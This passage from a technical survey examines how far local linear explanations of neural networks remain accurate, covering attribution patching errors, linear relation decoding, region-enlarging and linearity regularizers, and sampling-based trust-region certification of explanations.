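Activation patching tests which components of a model produce an answer. Researchers run the model on two similar prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure the change in output. Each component needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

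Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component's activation is $a$ in one run and $a'$ in the other, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot(a'-a),$$

where $M$ is a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct next token. This is the change that the local affine map at $a$ predicts. The two prompts determine the size of the step, which need not be small.

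Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which the estimate can miss an important component, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a token gives 99.9% of its attention to one other token and the rest to a third. The softmax is almost flat there, so the gradient is close to zero. If a patch lowers the score of the favoured token by 10, its attention weight falls to about 4%, but the gradient predicts a fall of only one percentage point. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. In Pythia-12B, this removed many cases in which the method had ranked an important component too low.

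The other problem is cancellation. A component may raise the output directly by 1.00 and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is $-0.99$, the estimated total is 0.01. The value error is only 0.09, which might be within a user's tolerance, but it is 90% of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues reduce such underestimates by blocking the gradient through each layer in turn and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They mainly compared rankings of components, which don't measure the size of the errors.

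In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the absolute error over the five components with the largest true effects, then divided the average by the range of true effects. They also tested a second-order correction, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta = a'-a$ and $H$ is the Hessian of $M$ at $a$, and a version that splits $\delta$ into five steps and recalculates the gradient and Hessian at the start of each. The table shows six of the combinations.

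| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

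Where the second-order correction worked well, the first-order error came mostly from ordinary curvature. For Pythia-410M on the name task, the step was so long that the correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, no correction helped much. Averaging the gradient at ten points along the path still left an error of 63.9% for Pythia-410M. With enough points, this average would equal the true effect, so either the gradient changes very sharply between the points or something besides curvature contributes to the error.

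Zhang and Wang trace most of the curvature to the network downstream of the patched component. For MLP neurons, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. They conclude that fixes aimed at the nearest nonlinearity, including the one by Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete. This is plausible, but they left the Kramár method out of their main comparison because it works on different components.

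Their reliability score estimates the relative error in advance:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

The numerator grows with the square of the step size, while the denominator grows linearly. If the higher-order terms are small, a component with a score of 0.5 over the full step would therefore have an error of roughly 10% after a fifth of that step. This gives a rough estimate of how far the approximation holds in one direction within a given relative error. Used as a warning sign on Pythia-410M, a score above 0.3 flagged 89% of the components with errors over 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

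*LAMP* (2025) estimates curvature from a model's outputs at perturbed inputs, without gradients, and uses the estimate to decide how far to perturb when fitting a linear surrogate. The chosen distance minimizes the surrogate's expected error, so it shrinks as the number of samples grows, whereas an approximate validity radius depends only on the model, the input and the tolerance.

Another approach is to check whether the combined effect of two patches equals the sum of their separate effects, as it must if the response is linear. *Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) uses this test alongside gradient predictions in GPT-2-style models, and reports that patches have a linear effect only within a limited range. Additivity alone is weaker evidence than a correct gradient prediction, since the effects of two patches can add even when each is nonlinear.

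### From one subject to another

An affine map calculated from some people or countries can also predict the model's output for others. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* with 47 relations, such as the instrument that a musician plays. They took the model's representation $s$ of a subject ("Miles Davis") at an intermediate layer and calculated the Jacobian, with respect to $s$, of the final hidden state, from which the model decodes the answer ("trumpet"). They averaged the Jacobians and offsets over eight subjects to get $W$ and $b$, then applied the map $\beta Ws + b$ to other subjects, where $\beta$ is a scaling factor.

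They measure accuracy by faithfulness, which is how often the map and the full model give the same first token. With GPT-J and the plain average ($\beta = 1$), faithfulness averaged 43% over the relations. It rose to 59% when they multiplied the slope by 2.25. Setting $\beta$ to zero, which ignores the subject, still gave 17%.

The slope needs this boost because $W$ underestimates how much the output changes. Along the line between two subjects, the true change was on average 2.5 times the predicted change for the sport a person plays, and 4.2 times for a country's capital. Hernandez and colleagues point to layer normalization, which discards changes in a vector's length, as a reason the predicted size can be wrong even when the direction is right.

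For capitals, the unscaled map captures only about a quarter of the change, and the boosted map captures little more than half. But the boosted map still gave the same capital as the model about 85% of the time. As with the clustered maps of digit classifiers, a map's top answer can match the model's even when its output values have large errors.

The results also depended heavily on the relation and the layer. For company chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J answered many of the questions correctly. For sports, the map worked with subject representations from layers 7 to 17, but faithfulness dropped sharply at later layers.

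The derivatives carry useful information, since a linear regression on eight subjects and their outputs, without derivatives, was less faithful than the averaged Jacobian. But the average is not the local affine map of any one subject, so its success doesn't show how far a single map would hold. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) finds that, for relations between word forms, the mean Jacobian works nearly as well without the offset. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the affine map directly instead of calculating a Jacobian. A fitted map can be accurate across many subjects even if the derivative at each one gives a poor approximation for the others.

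### No crossings to count

GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma all use smooth activation functions, so experiments on them cannot relate error to the number of boundary crossings. Nor can they show whether the effects of successive switches cancel, or whether a small exact radius goes with a small approximate one. One could count crossings in a transformer with ReLU neurons by freezing its attention weights and normalization divisors but letting the neurons switch. This would make the model piecewise affine, but the counts would describe the frozen model, not the original.

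The second-order tools don't carry over either, because the outputs of a ReLU network have no curvature inside an exact region. The Hessian and the reliability score are therefore zero, however close the next boundary is. For network (c) from the earlier comparison, $f(x) = x + 2\max(0, x-0.5)$, the score for a step from 0 to 1 is zero, but the local affine map predicts a change of 1 when the true change is 2. Splitting the step into five equal parts would reduce the error to 0.2, because the gradients at 0.6 and 0.8 include the neuron that switched at 0.5.

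## Training experiments that enlarge regions or straighten the function

A training penalty can make a ReLU network's exact regions many times larger, and on simple datasets this reduces accuracy only slightly. Other penalties make the loss closer to linear over a chosen distance. It is unclear how much enlarging the regions reduces drift beyond their borders, because none of these experiments measured both the exact radius and the drift of the same network.

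### Pushing the nearest boundary away

The most direct way to enlarge exact regions is to include the exact radius in the training objective. Lee and colleagues started from

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell(x,y) - \lambda \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2}\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and biases, $\ell$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the radius counts. This is hard to optimize. The ratio can grow without limit as a gradient approaches zero, and only the nearest neuron affects the minimum.

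They therefore separated the two parts of the ratio. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, changes neither the function nor the boundaries. So one can require every pre-activation to have a size of at least 1 at every training input, provided that none is exactly zero. Under that requirement, small gradients guarantee a large radius. The final penalty is the average over all hidden neurons of

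$$\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2^2 + C\max(0,\,1-|z_j(x)|).$$

The first term makes pre-activations change slowly with the input, and the second keeps them away from zero. The table shows the results on MNIST test images.

| Training | Accuracy | Median exact radius | Largest exact radius | Regions among 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| Penalty, $C=0.25$ | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
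| Penalty, $C=1$ | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median radius rose about 15-fold at the same accuracy and about 50-fold when accuracy fell by one percentage point. The larger median is still only about a quarter of the distance an image moves when every pixel changes by one grey level. In the network with 97% accuracy, some regions contained similar-looking digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7. The median radius rose less in a recurrent network that identified speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels, about threefold at equal accuracy and 20-fold when accuracy fell by one point.

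The drift at a boundary crossing is $\|c_j\|\,\|r_j\|$, where $c_j$ is the neuron's effect on the output. The penalty does not include $c_j$, so it directly reduces only the gradient $r_j$. A neuron with zero incoming weights and a bias of $-1$ incurs no penalty, so a network can also enlarge its regions by making neurons inactive for every input. The remaining bends may then be larger.

Lee and colleagues measured drift only in their photograph experiment, which used an 18-layer ResNet on Caltech-256. In that experiment, they estimated the gradient penalty from a random subset of input features. For each of 1,024 test images, they averaged the drift of the true class's gradient over 8,000 random points, changing each pixel by at most 8/256. They also searched for the point with the largest drift, using a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by trial and error. An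 ordinary gradient search would not work because the Jacobian is constant within each region, so the drift's gradient is zero there.

The median of the average drift fell by 6%, from 777 to 732, and so did the median of the worst drift found, from 1,118 to 1,047. For the image with the largest drift, the worst value fell by 29%. Accuracy stayed at about 81%. The drift figures are absolute, and the penalty favours small gradients, so part of the reduction may come from smaller coefficients rather than more stable ones. Without exact radii for this network, it isn't known whether its regions grew.

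### Keeping class changes at a distance as well

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, combined the exact radius with the distance at which the local affine map predicts a change of class. For an image with true class $y$, this second distance is

$$d_D(x) = \min_{s\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_s(x)}{\|J_y(x)-J_s(x)\|},$$

where $J_s(x)$ is row $s$ of the Jacobian and the norm is the dual of the one that measures distance. It is negative if the network misclassifies the image. Their maximum margin regularizer adds

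$$\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{r_{\text{exact}}(x)}{m_B}\Big)+\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_D(x)}{m_D}\Big)$$

to the loss, so each distance stops mattering once it reaches its target, $m_B$ or $m_D$. To move more boundaries at each update, they averaged the first term over the nearest 10% of hidden neurons early in training and narrowed this to 2% by the end.

If a correctly classified image's $d_D$ is no larger than its exact radius, the affine map is still exact where it predicts the class change, so the explanation holds all the way to the nearest input with a different class. The table shows the share of test images for which Croce and colleagues could establish this.

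| Network and data | Test error, ordinary | Test error, penalty | Share of images, ordinary | Share of images, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 1.59% | 1.51% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| One hidden layer, Fashion-MNIST | 9.61% | 10.22% | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| One hidden layer, traffic signs | 12.27% | 11.15% | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Ten hidden layers, traffic signs | 11.28% | 12.82% | 0.14% | 94.86% |
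| Convolutional, traffic signs | 6.73% | 7.40% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the network with one hidden layer, nearly every traffic sign image lies in a region that extends to the nearest class change, which is at an average Euclidean distance of 0.69. The convolutional network makes fewer errors, but none of the images lie in a region that extends to the nearest class change.

For the penalized MNIST network with one hidden layer, the smaller of the two distances averaged 0.22, counting only movements that keep pixel values valid. The exact radius, measured the same way, must therefore average at least 0.22, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by about two grey levels. That is far larger than the radii in Lee and colleagues' networks, although theirs had more layers.

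Accuracy fell more when Croce and colleagues tuned the penalty for robustness to a fixed change per pixel. A convolutional network's test error rose from 9.5% to 14.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 24.6% to 34.6% on CIFAR-10.

They also trained networks without the region term, keeping only the term for $d_D$, and compared networks with similar test errors. In all six comparisons, removing the region term reduced the distance within which they could prove that the class stays the same. For a network with ten hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, the average provable distance was 0.68 with the region term and 0.13 without it. The average distance at which an attack succeeded barely changed, at 1.18 with the term and 1.15 without it, and neither version was consistently better on this measure across the six comparisons. The region term therefore made the networks easier to verify, but there is no clear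 sign that it made them harder to attack.

Neither distance measures drift. Croce and colleagues also published pictures of the loss gradient, which in the penalized networks concentrates more on the digit or traffic sign. But each picture shows the gradient at a single image, so it doesn't show how the gradient changes nearby.

### Penalizing the largest gap

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalized nonlinearity itself. Their measure is the largest gap in a ball between the loss and its first-order expansion:

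$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

The ball contains every image that differs from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. If the output being explained is the loss, $\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$ is the largest value error within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and the approximate validity radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which $\gamma(\varepsilon,x)\le\tau$.

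To estimate $\gamma$, Qin and colleagues ran 50 steps of projected gradient ascent. Each step calculates how the gap changes with $\delta$, moves $\delta$ in a direction that increases the gap, and then cuts any pixel change larger than $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$. The search may miss the largest gap, so it gives only a lower bound on $\gamma$. It can therefore show that an explanation breaks the tolerance within distance $\varepsilon$, but not that it stays within the tolerance.

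For a logit of a ReLU network, the gap is zero throughout the exact region, so a search that starts at $x$ has zero gradient and never moves. Qin and colleagues' training algorithm starts from a random point in the ball, which would usually avoid this problem.

They first used $\gamma$ to study adversarial training, in which each update uses images altered to raise the loss. A stronger attack takes more gradient steps to find these images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, networks trained against one or two steps had a $\gamma$ of around 10 and classified no images correctly under a strong attack. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and accuracy under attack was about 46%. Training against a weak attack can cause gradient obfuscation, in which the loss surface becomes so jagged that an attack with only a few gradient steps misses images that would fool the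 network.

Their local linearity regularizer avoids the jagged surface by penalizing the gap. The objective is

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta^*\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the point that the search found, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The justification is an inequality that holds for every $\delta$ in the ball:

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

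The change in loss is the predicted change plus the prediction error, so its magnitude is at most the sum of their magnitudes. Robustness requires both terms to be small, but an accurate explanation requires only a small prediction error $\gamma$.

On CIFAR-10, the larger of the two networks classified 52.8% of test images correctly under the strongest attack, compared with 49.8% after adversarial training. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the figures were 47.0% and 39.7% for changes of up to 4/255. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was also higher, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. The method worked much less well for changes of up to 16/255, with accuracy of 51.2% on unaltered photographs and 6.1% under attack.

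Penalizing the gap alone ($\mu=0$) also worked. With only two search steps during training, a CIFAR-10 network reached values of $\gamma$ similar to those after 20-step adversarial training and had 44.5% accuracy under attack. Two-step adversarial training gave much larger values of $\gamma$ and zero accuracy under attack. With a single search step, the gap penalty also failed, and accuracy under attack was 1.6%.

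All the networks trained with this regularizer use softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU, because the method needs a smooth loss. These networks have no exact regions, so although the experiments show that training can straighten a function, they don't show how straightening affects a ReLU network's boundaries.

### A gap in the loss is not a gap in a logit

The size of $\gamma$ is not evidence for or against the accuracy of a logit's explanation. With two classes, let $m$ be the true class's logit minus the other logit. The cross-entropy loss, which Qin and colleagues use, is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which curves even where the logits are affine.

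Suppose $m$ rises from 0 to 2 inside one exact region. The loss starts at 0.69, and its first-order expansion predicts $-0.31$ at the end, although this loss cannot be negative. The actual value is 0.13, a gap of 0.43, even though the local affine map makes no error on the logits. Now suppose $m$ is 10 at $x$, and the local affine map predicts that it rises to 12 when it actually stays at 10. The prediction of $m$ is off by 2, but the gap in the loss is only about 0.0001.

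Reducing $\gamma$ also tends to flatten the loss. Qin and colleagues show that if a certain quadratic approximation of the cross-entropy loss is accurate, the predicted change $|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|$ is at most about

$$\sqrt{2\gamma(\varepsilon,x)/p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. With $p=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the limit is 0.47. No such limit applies to a logit, which can be steep and perfectly straight. A lower $\gamma$ may therefore mean that the network responds less to its input, without its logits following their local affine maps any more closely in relative terms.

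### A measurement on ImageNet transformers

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba compared three versions of a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with smooth activation functions and attention. Like the language models discussed earlier, it has no exact regions. One version was trained normally, another adversarially, and the third with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient at unaltered images.

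The table gives the local linearity error on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Each measurement uses two random points within 4/255 of an image and a third random point on the segment between them. The error is the squared gap between the loss at the third point and the straight line joining the losses at the first two, averaged over random choices of the points. The table also gives the average length of the loss gradient and the normalized curvature, which is the norm of the loss's Hessian divided by the length of its gradient, both measured on 3,200 images.

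| Training | Local linearity error | Gradient length | Normalized curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00355 | 28.7 | about 10,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0000186 | 0.31 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial | 0.0000082 | 0.31 | 2.17 |

The robustly trained models had errors about two orders of magnitude smaller. The measure squares the gap, so the gap itself shrank by a factor of only about 10 to 20. The measure also averages over random points rather than taking the worst case, and it compares the loss with a chord instead of the local affine map at the image.

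The gradient shrank by a factor of about 90, more than the gap did, so the error in random directions may have grown as a share of the change that the local map predicts. The normalized curvature fell more than a thousandfold, which suggests the opposite, but it measures curvature in the most curved direction at the image itself. Most of these averages are smaller than their standard deviations, so a few images may dominate them. On another 1,000 images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the direction of an attack and found that the gradient's size still increased considerably in both robust models.

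Results from smooth networks may not carry over to ReLU networks. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to a ResNet-50, accuracy under attack was 30.0% with a smooth activation function and 6.8% with ReLU. They attribute the low ReLU accuracy to the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient. Adversarial training depended much less on the activation function, giving 32.6% with the smooth function and 31.6% with ReLU.

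### Whether larger regions reduce drift

Drift is zero inside an exact region, so enlarging the region removes any drift that used to occur within its new borders. In Croce and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, the enlarged region can contain every input up to the nearest class change. In Lee and colleagues' MNIST networks, the new borders are still very close to most images, so how far the explanation holds depends on the drift beyond them.

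Larger regions may help very little there. In network (b) from the earlier comparison, the slope rises by 0.01 at each of a hundred boundaries spaced 0.01 apart. Replacing them with ten boundaries spaced 0.1 apart, each raising the slope by 0.1, makes the exact radius at zero ten times larger. But just past $x=0.5$ the slope is still wrong by 0.5, and with a tolerance of 0.05 the approximate validity radius rises only from 0.321 to 0.367. If the training data require the slope to change by a certain amount, spreading the boundaries out makes each bend sharper.

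Drift can fall while regions stay small. For example, shrinking the last layer's weights reduces drift, but it also shrinks the logits, so the explanation doesn't improve in relative terms. Gamba and colleagues' widest ResNet18s are more informative, because they stayed closer to their chords despite crossing more regions, but the researchers did not measure drift.

A direct test would train the same ReLU network with and without a region penalty and measure the exact radius and the drift in each. It would need to measure drift at a fixed distance beyond both exact radii, and relative to the size of the Jacobian, so that smaller coefficients aren't mistaken for more stable ones. Lee and colleagues' MNIST networks would be small enough for this.

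## Estimating an approximate validity radius by sampling

Anyone who can query a model can estimate an approximate validity radius without the weights. They evaluate the model at random inputs around $x$, compare the outputs with the explanation's predictions, and widen the search until an error exceeds the tolerance. In high dimensions the estimate is likely to be too large, because random inputs almost never land where the explanation's error is largest. With access to a ReLU network's weights, one can search for those high-error inputs directly.

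### The largest cube that passes

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, pose nearly the same problem. They take a model $g$ and an explanation $e$ computed at $x$, and define the fidelity of the explanation at another input $x'$ as

$$1-|g(x')-e(x')|.$$

They then look for the largest half-width $w$ such that the fidelity is at least $\theta$ throughout the cube of inputs whose features each differ from those of $x$ by at most $w$. If the explanation is the local affine map, the value error is one minus the fidelity, so the largest half-width is the approximate validity radius for $\tau=1-\theta$, with distance measured as the largest change in any single feature. Their main experiments use $\theta=0.75$, which for a classifier means a tolerance of 0.25 in predicted probability.

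The algorithm starts with a cube of a chosen half-width and queries up to $Q$ points in it. If every point passes, the algorithm doubles the half-width, or moves halfway to a known upper limit if that is nearer. It then queries only the shell between the old cube and the new one. If a point fails, the algorithm lowers the upper limit and tries a half-width midway between that limit and the half-width of the last cube that passed. After ten rounds, it returns the largest half-width that passed.

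Skipping the inner cube saves few queries when the half-width doubles, because with ten features the inner cube holds only 1/1,024 of the larger cube's volume. Also, if the sampler misses a bad point in a shell, later rounds can't find it because they never sample that shell again.

There are three ways to choose the points in a shell:

- Uniform sampling spends all $Q$ queries on independent random points.
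- Incremental sampling divides the queries over about $\log_2 Q$ rounds. It draws 2 random centres in the first round, 4 in the second and so on, and queries points from a narrow Gaussian distribution around each centre.
- Adaptive sampling also starts from random centres, but repeatedly drops the half whose surroundings had the higher fidelity and spends the freed queries on the rest.

### What the guarantee depends on

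Let $p$ be the share of a shell in which the fidelity is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value in the whole cube. The probability that $Q$ uniform draws all miss this part is $(1-p)^Q$, which is at most $e^{-Qp}$. So with probability at least

$$1-e^{-Qp},$$

the lowest fidelity in the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of the true minimum. If the cube breaks the threshold by more than $\varepsilon$, the algorithm wrongly passes it with probability at most $e^{-Qp}$. The guarantees for the other two strategies have the same form, but depend on the queries around a single centre and on how many of those land near the minimum.

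When $p$ is 1%, 300 queries reduce the risk of missing a bad area to 5%, but when $p$ is one in a million, reaching the same risk takes three million queries. The user doesn't know $p$, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it by fitting a smooth density to the fidelities in the sample. The estimate is a weak point because the sample contains little information about a bad area it never reached.

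### A test with a known answer

The method was checked on a function built to have a known half-width. Near the origin, the function is the sum of the features, $x_1+\dots+x_d$, and the explanation is 0.75 times that sum. The error is therefore $0.25\,|x_1+\dots+x_d|$, which reaches the tolerance of 0.25 when the sum reaches 1. In a cube of half-width $w$, the largest sum is $dw$, at the corner where every feature equals $w$, so the true half-width is $1/d$.

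The table shows average estimates over ten runs. The last column shows the estimates from a general-purpose optimizer that also uses only queries and runs inside the same outer search.

| Features | True half-width | Queries per shell | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.142 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
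| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.000063 | 0.000051 | 0.000058 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.000089 | 0.000091 | 0.000094 | 0.000093 |

With ten features and ten queries, the estimates range from about a third of the true radius to three times it. With 10,000 queries, they are close to the true radius. With 10,000 features, all three strategies come within 11% of the true radius and underestimate it, which is the safer error. Uniform sampling took about 5 seconds, while the optimizer took 73 minutes.

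Random queries can't have located the limit in $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions. At a random point in a cube of half-width $w$, positive and negative features mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about $w\sqrt{d/3}$, which is 173 times smaller than at the worst corner. In a cube of half-width 0.001, ten times the true limit, the worst error is 2.5, but the probability that a random point has an error above 0.25 is less than one in $10^{60}$. With 10,000 queries, uniform sampling starts to find failures only at a half-width of about 0.0045, or 45 times the true limit. Sampling from Gaussians around random centres barely helps, because the Gaussians are so narrow that they shift a point's sum by at most about 0.02% of its typical size.

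The accuracy probably comes from the rule for lowering the upper limit. A failing point shows only that the true half-width is smaller than the point's *largest* difference from $x$ in any one feature. Dhurandhar and colleagues instead set the limit to the *smallest* such difference beyond the last cube that passed. If the search starts at half-width 1, as the results for a single feature suggest, nearly every point in the first cube fails. The smallest of a random point's $d$ differences is on average $1/(d+1)$, which is almost exactly the true half-width in this test. The smaller cubes then all pass, and the search converges to just below the limit.

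An experiment in their appendix supports this reading. When they used the largest or the average difference instead, the estimates were too large in high dimensions. They take this as a reason to prefer the smallest difference, but that rule can fail badly on other functions. Suppose the output and the explanation depend on only one of 10,000 features, with slopes of 1 and 0.75 respectively. The true half-width is 1. A search that starts at half-width 4 would almost certainly hit a failing point at once, lower the limit to around 0.0004 and never go above it again.

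The estimated guarantee also fails in this test. With ten features and 10,000 uniform queries, the estimated probability that the lowest fidelity in the sample is within 0.01 of the true minimum is 1.000. But in the cube of half-width 0.1, the points with fidelity that close to the minimum lie in two opposite corners and take up about $6\times10^{-14}$ of the volume. The probability of hitting one with 10,000 queries is less than one in a billion. A second bound, which extrapolates from the gap between the two lowest fidelities in the sample, gave 0.317 for ten features and 0.07 for 10,000. These values are still too high, but a user who saw them would at least be cautious.

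### Photographs and tabular data

The tests on real data covered five examples from each of four datasets. The two image datasets were ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier, and CIFAR-10, with a VGG11. The two tabular datasets were Arrhythmia, with 195 features, and HELOC, a credit dataset with 23. For the tabular data, the model was an ensemble of decision trees.

As the number of queries grew, the three sampling strategies and the optimizer converged to roughly the same half-widths in most cases, and the sampling strategies were much faster than the optimizer. Uniform sampling worked best on the tabular data, incremental sampling on CIFAR-10 and adaptive sampling on ImageNet. The true half-widths are unknown, and agreement between the methods is only weak evidence that their estimates are accurate, because they share an outer search and a rule for lowering the limit.

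Dhurandhar and colleagues also compared LIME with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. LIME's cubes were typically much wider, but at the input itself SHAP usually reproduces the model's output and LIME often does not. For one HELOC applicant, LIME's fidelity at the input was only 0.87. For another it was below 0.75, so LIME had no valid cube, while SHAP did. The image comparison is weak evidence because they fitted LIME to only 100 perturbed copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 10 of each ImageNet photograph to save time.

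The same trade-off applies to the local affine map. In network (b), whose slope rises by 0.01 at each of a hundred boundaries, the local affine map at zero stays within 0.05 of the output up to a distance of 0.321. The line $0.038+1.15x$ stays within 0.05 up to about 0.59, but it is wrong by 0.038 at zero, and 1.15 is not the network's slope there. A wider radius may therefore just mean that the explanation describes the neighbourhood on average and the input itself less well.

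### Reusing explanations, and how few records fall inside

One practical use for a trust region is to apply the same explanation to every record inside it. On HELOC, Dhurandhar and colleagues picked records at random, computed a LIME explanation and a cube for each, and reused the explanation for the other records that the cube covered. This cut the number of explanations about tenfold and the number of queries by about 80%.

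However, they counted a record as covered even if only the 60% of its features that LIME ranked highest fell within the cube's range. When they required 80%, almost no cube covered another record. Most of the reuse was therefore outside the cubes, where the guarantee does not apply. They measured the fidelity of the reused explanations directly, and it stayed above 0.75 on average. They excluded records for which LIME missed the threshold even on the record itself.

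New explanations for the covered records shared 85% of their top five features with the reused explanation, modestly more than the 77% for random records that were not covered.

Cubes that contain almost no other data are to be expected in high dimensions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) studies an auditor who sees a random sample of cases with the model's decisions and explanations but cannot choose queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove there that the number of cases needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest probability that a new case falls inside an explanation's region. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. If a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is applied throughout a ball around that point, either it mislabels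 at least a sixth of the data in the ball or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all data. With 23 features, that bound is one case in 31 billion.

Choosing the queries provides enough test points, but most of them are unlike any real case. A lender who only wants to know whether an explanation holds for similar applicants would do better to test it on the nearest real applicants. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which replaces many local explanations with a small set, measures each explanation's average error on the nearest records in the data. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) also sets a threshold for faithfulness, but certifies a range of operating conditions instead of a cube around one input. Its guarantee holds only while new data resemble the calibration data or differ from them by a bounded amount.

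### Average error and worst error

Much of the work on local explanations averages the error instead of searching for the point where it is worst. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) takes the root-mean-square error over 50,000 random points within a fixed radius. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula for Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure, which is the average squared difference between an explanation's predicted change in output and the actual change. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) also averages a squared error over a distribution around the input, with a parameter that controls the distribution's spread.

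Sampling estimates such averages well, even in high dimensions, but an average does not bound the worst error. In the synthetic test with 10,000 features, the root-mean-square error stays within 0.25 up to a half-width of 0.017, which is 173 times the half-width limit for the worst error. The larger half-width is appropriate for a user who expects random measurement noise in every feature, but it would mislead an applicant who plans to raise several features at once because the explanation gives them positive coefficients.

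### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance of 0.25 makes sense for a probability, but a logit has no natural scale. Like absolute deviation, the value error depends on the scale of the last layer, so the tolerance should depend on how much the output varies.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends describing the region where a local explanation is valid, and suggests $R^2$ in the neighbourhood as a check. *ABLE* (2025) calculates this on held-out points made by adding noise to the input. For the local affine map,

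$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{average of }(f-A_x)^2}{\text{variance of } f},$$

with both terms measured over the same neighbourhood. An $R^2$ of 0.9 means that the root-mean-square error is 32% of the output's standard deviation there.

The variance in the denominator of $R^2$ changes with the radius, and where the output is almost flat, a negligible error can make $R^2$ negative. For a validity radius, it is simpler to set the tolerance $\tau$ to a fixed share of the logit's standard deviation $s$ over a held-out dataset. If $s=4$ and the user accepts 5%, then $\tau=0.2$. Rescaling the last layer then changes $s$, $\tau$ and the value error by the same factor, so the radius stays the same.

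If the tolerance is generous, even a useless explanation can pass the test. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that certifying a model's robustness is the special case of their problem in which the explanation is a constant. With $\theta=0.75$, an explanation that ignores every feature and repeats the prediction at $x$ passes wherever the probability changes by no more than 0.25. The radius for this constant explanation is therefore a useful baseline. In network (b), with a tolerance of 0.05, the constant explanation stays within tolerance to a distance of about 0.05 and the local affine map to 0.321, so including the slope extends the radius about sixfold. If the two radii are nearly equal, the test provides little evidence for the coefficients.

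### Searching a ReLU network

When the weights are available, the search can start at the exact radius instead of zero, then double the half-width and sample each new shell as before. This quickly detects explanations that fail over a large part of the shell.

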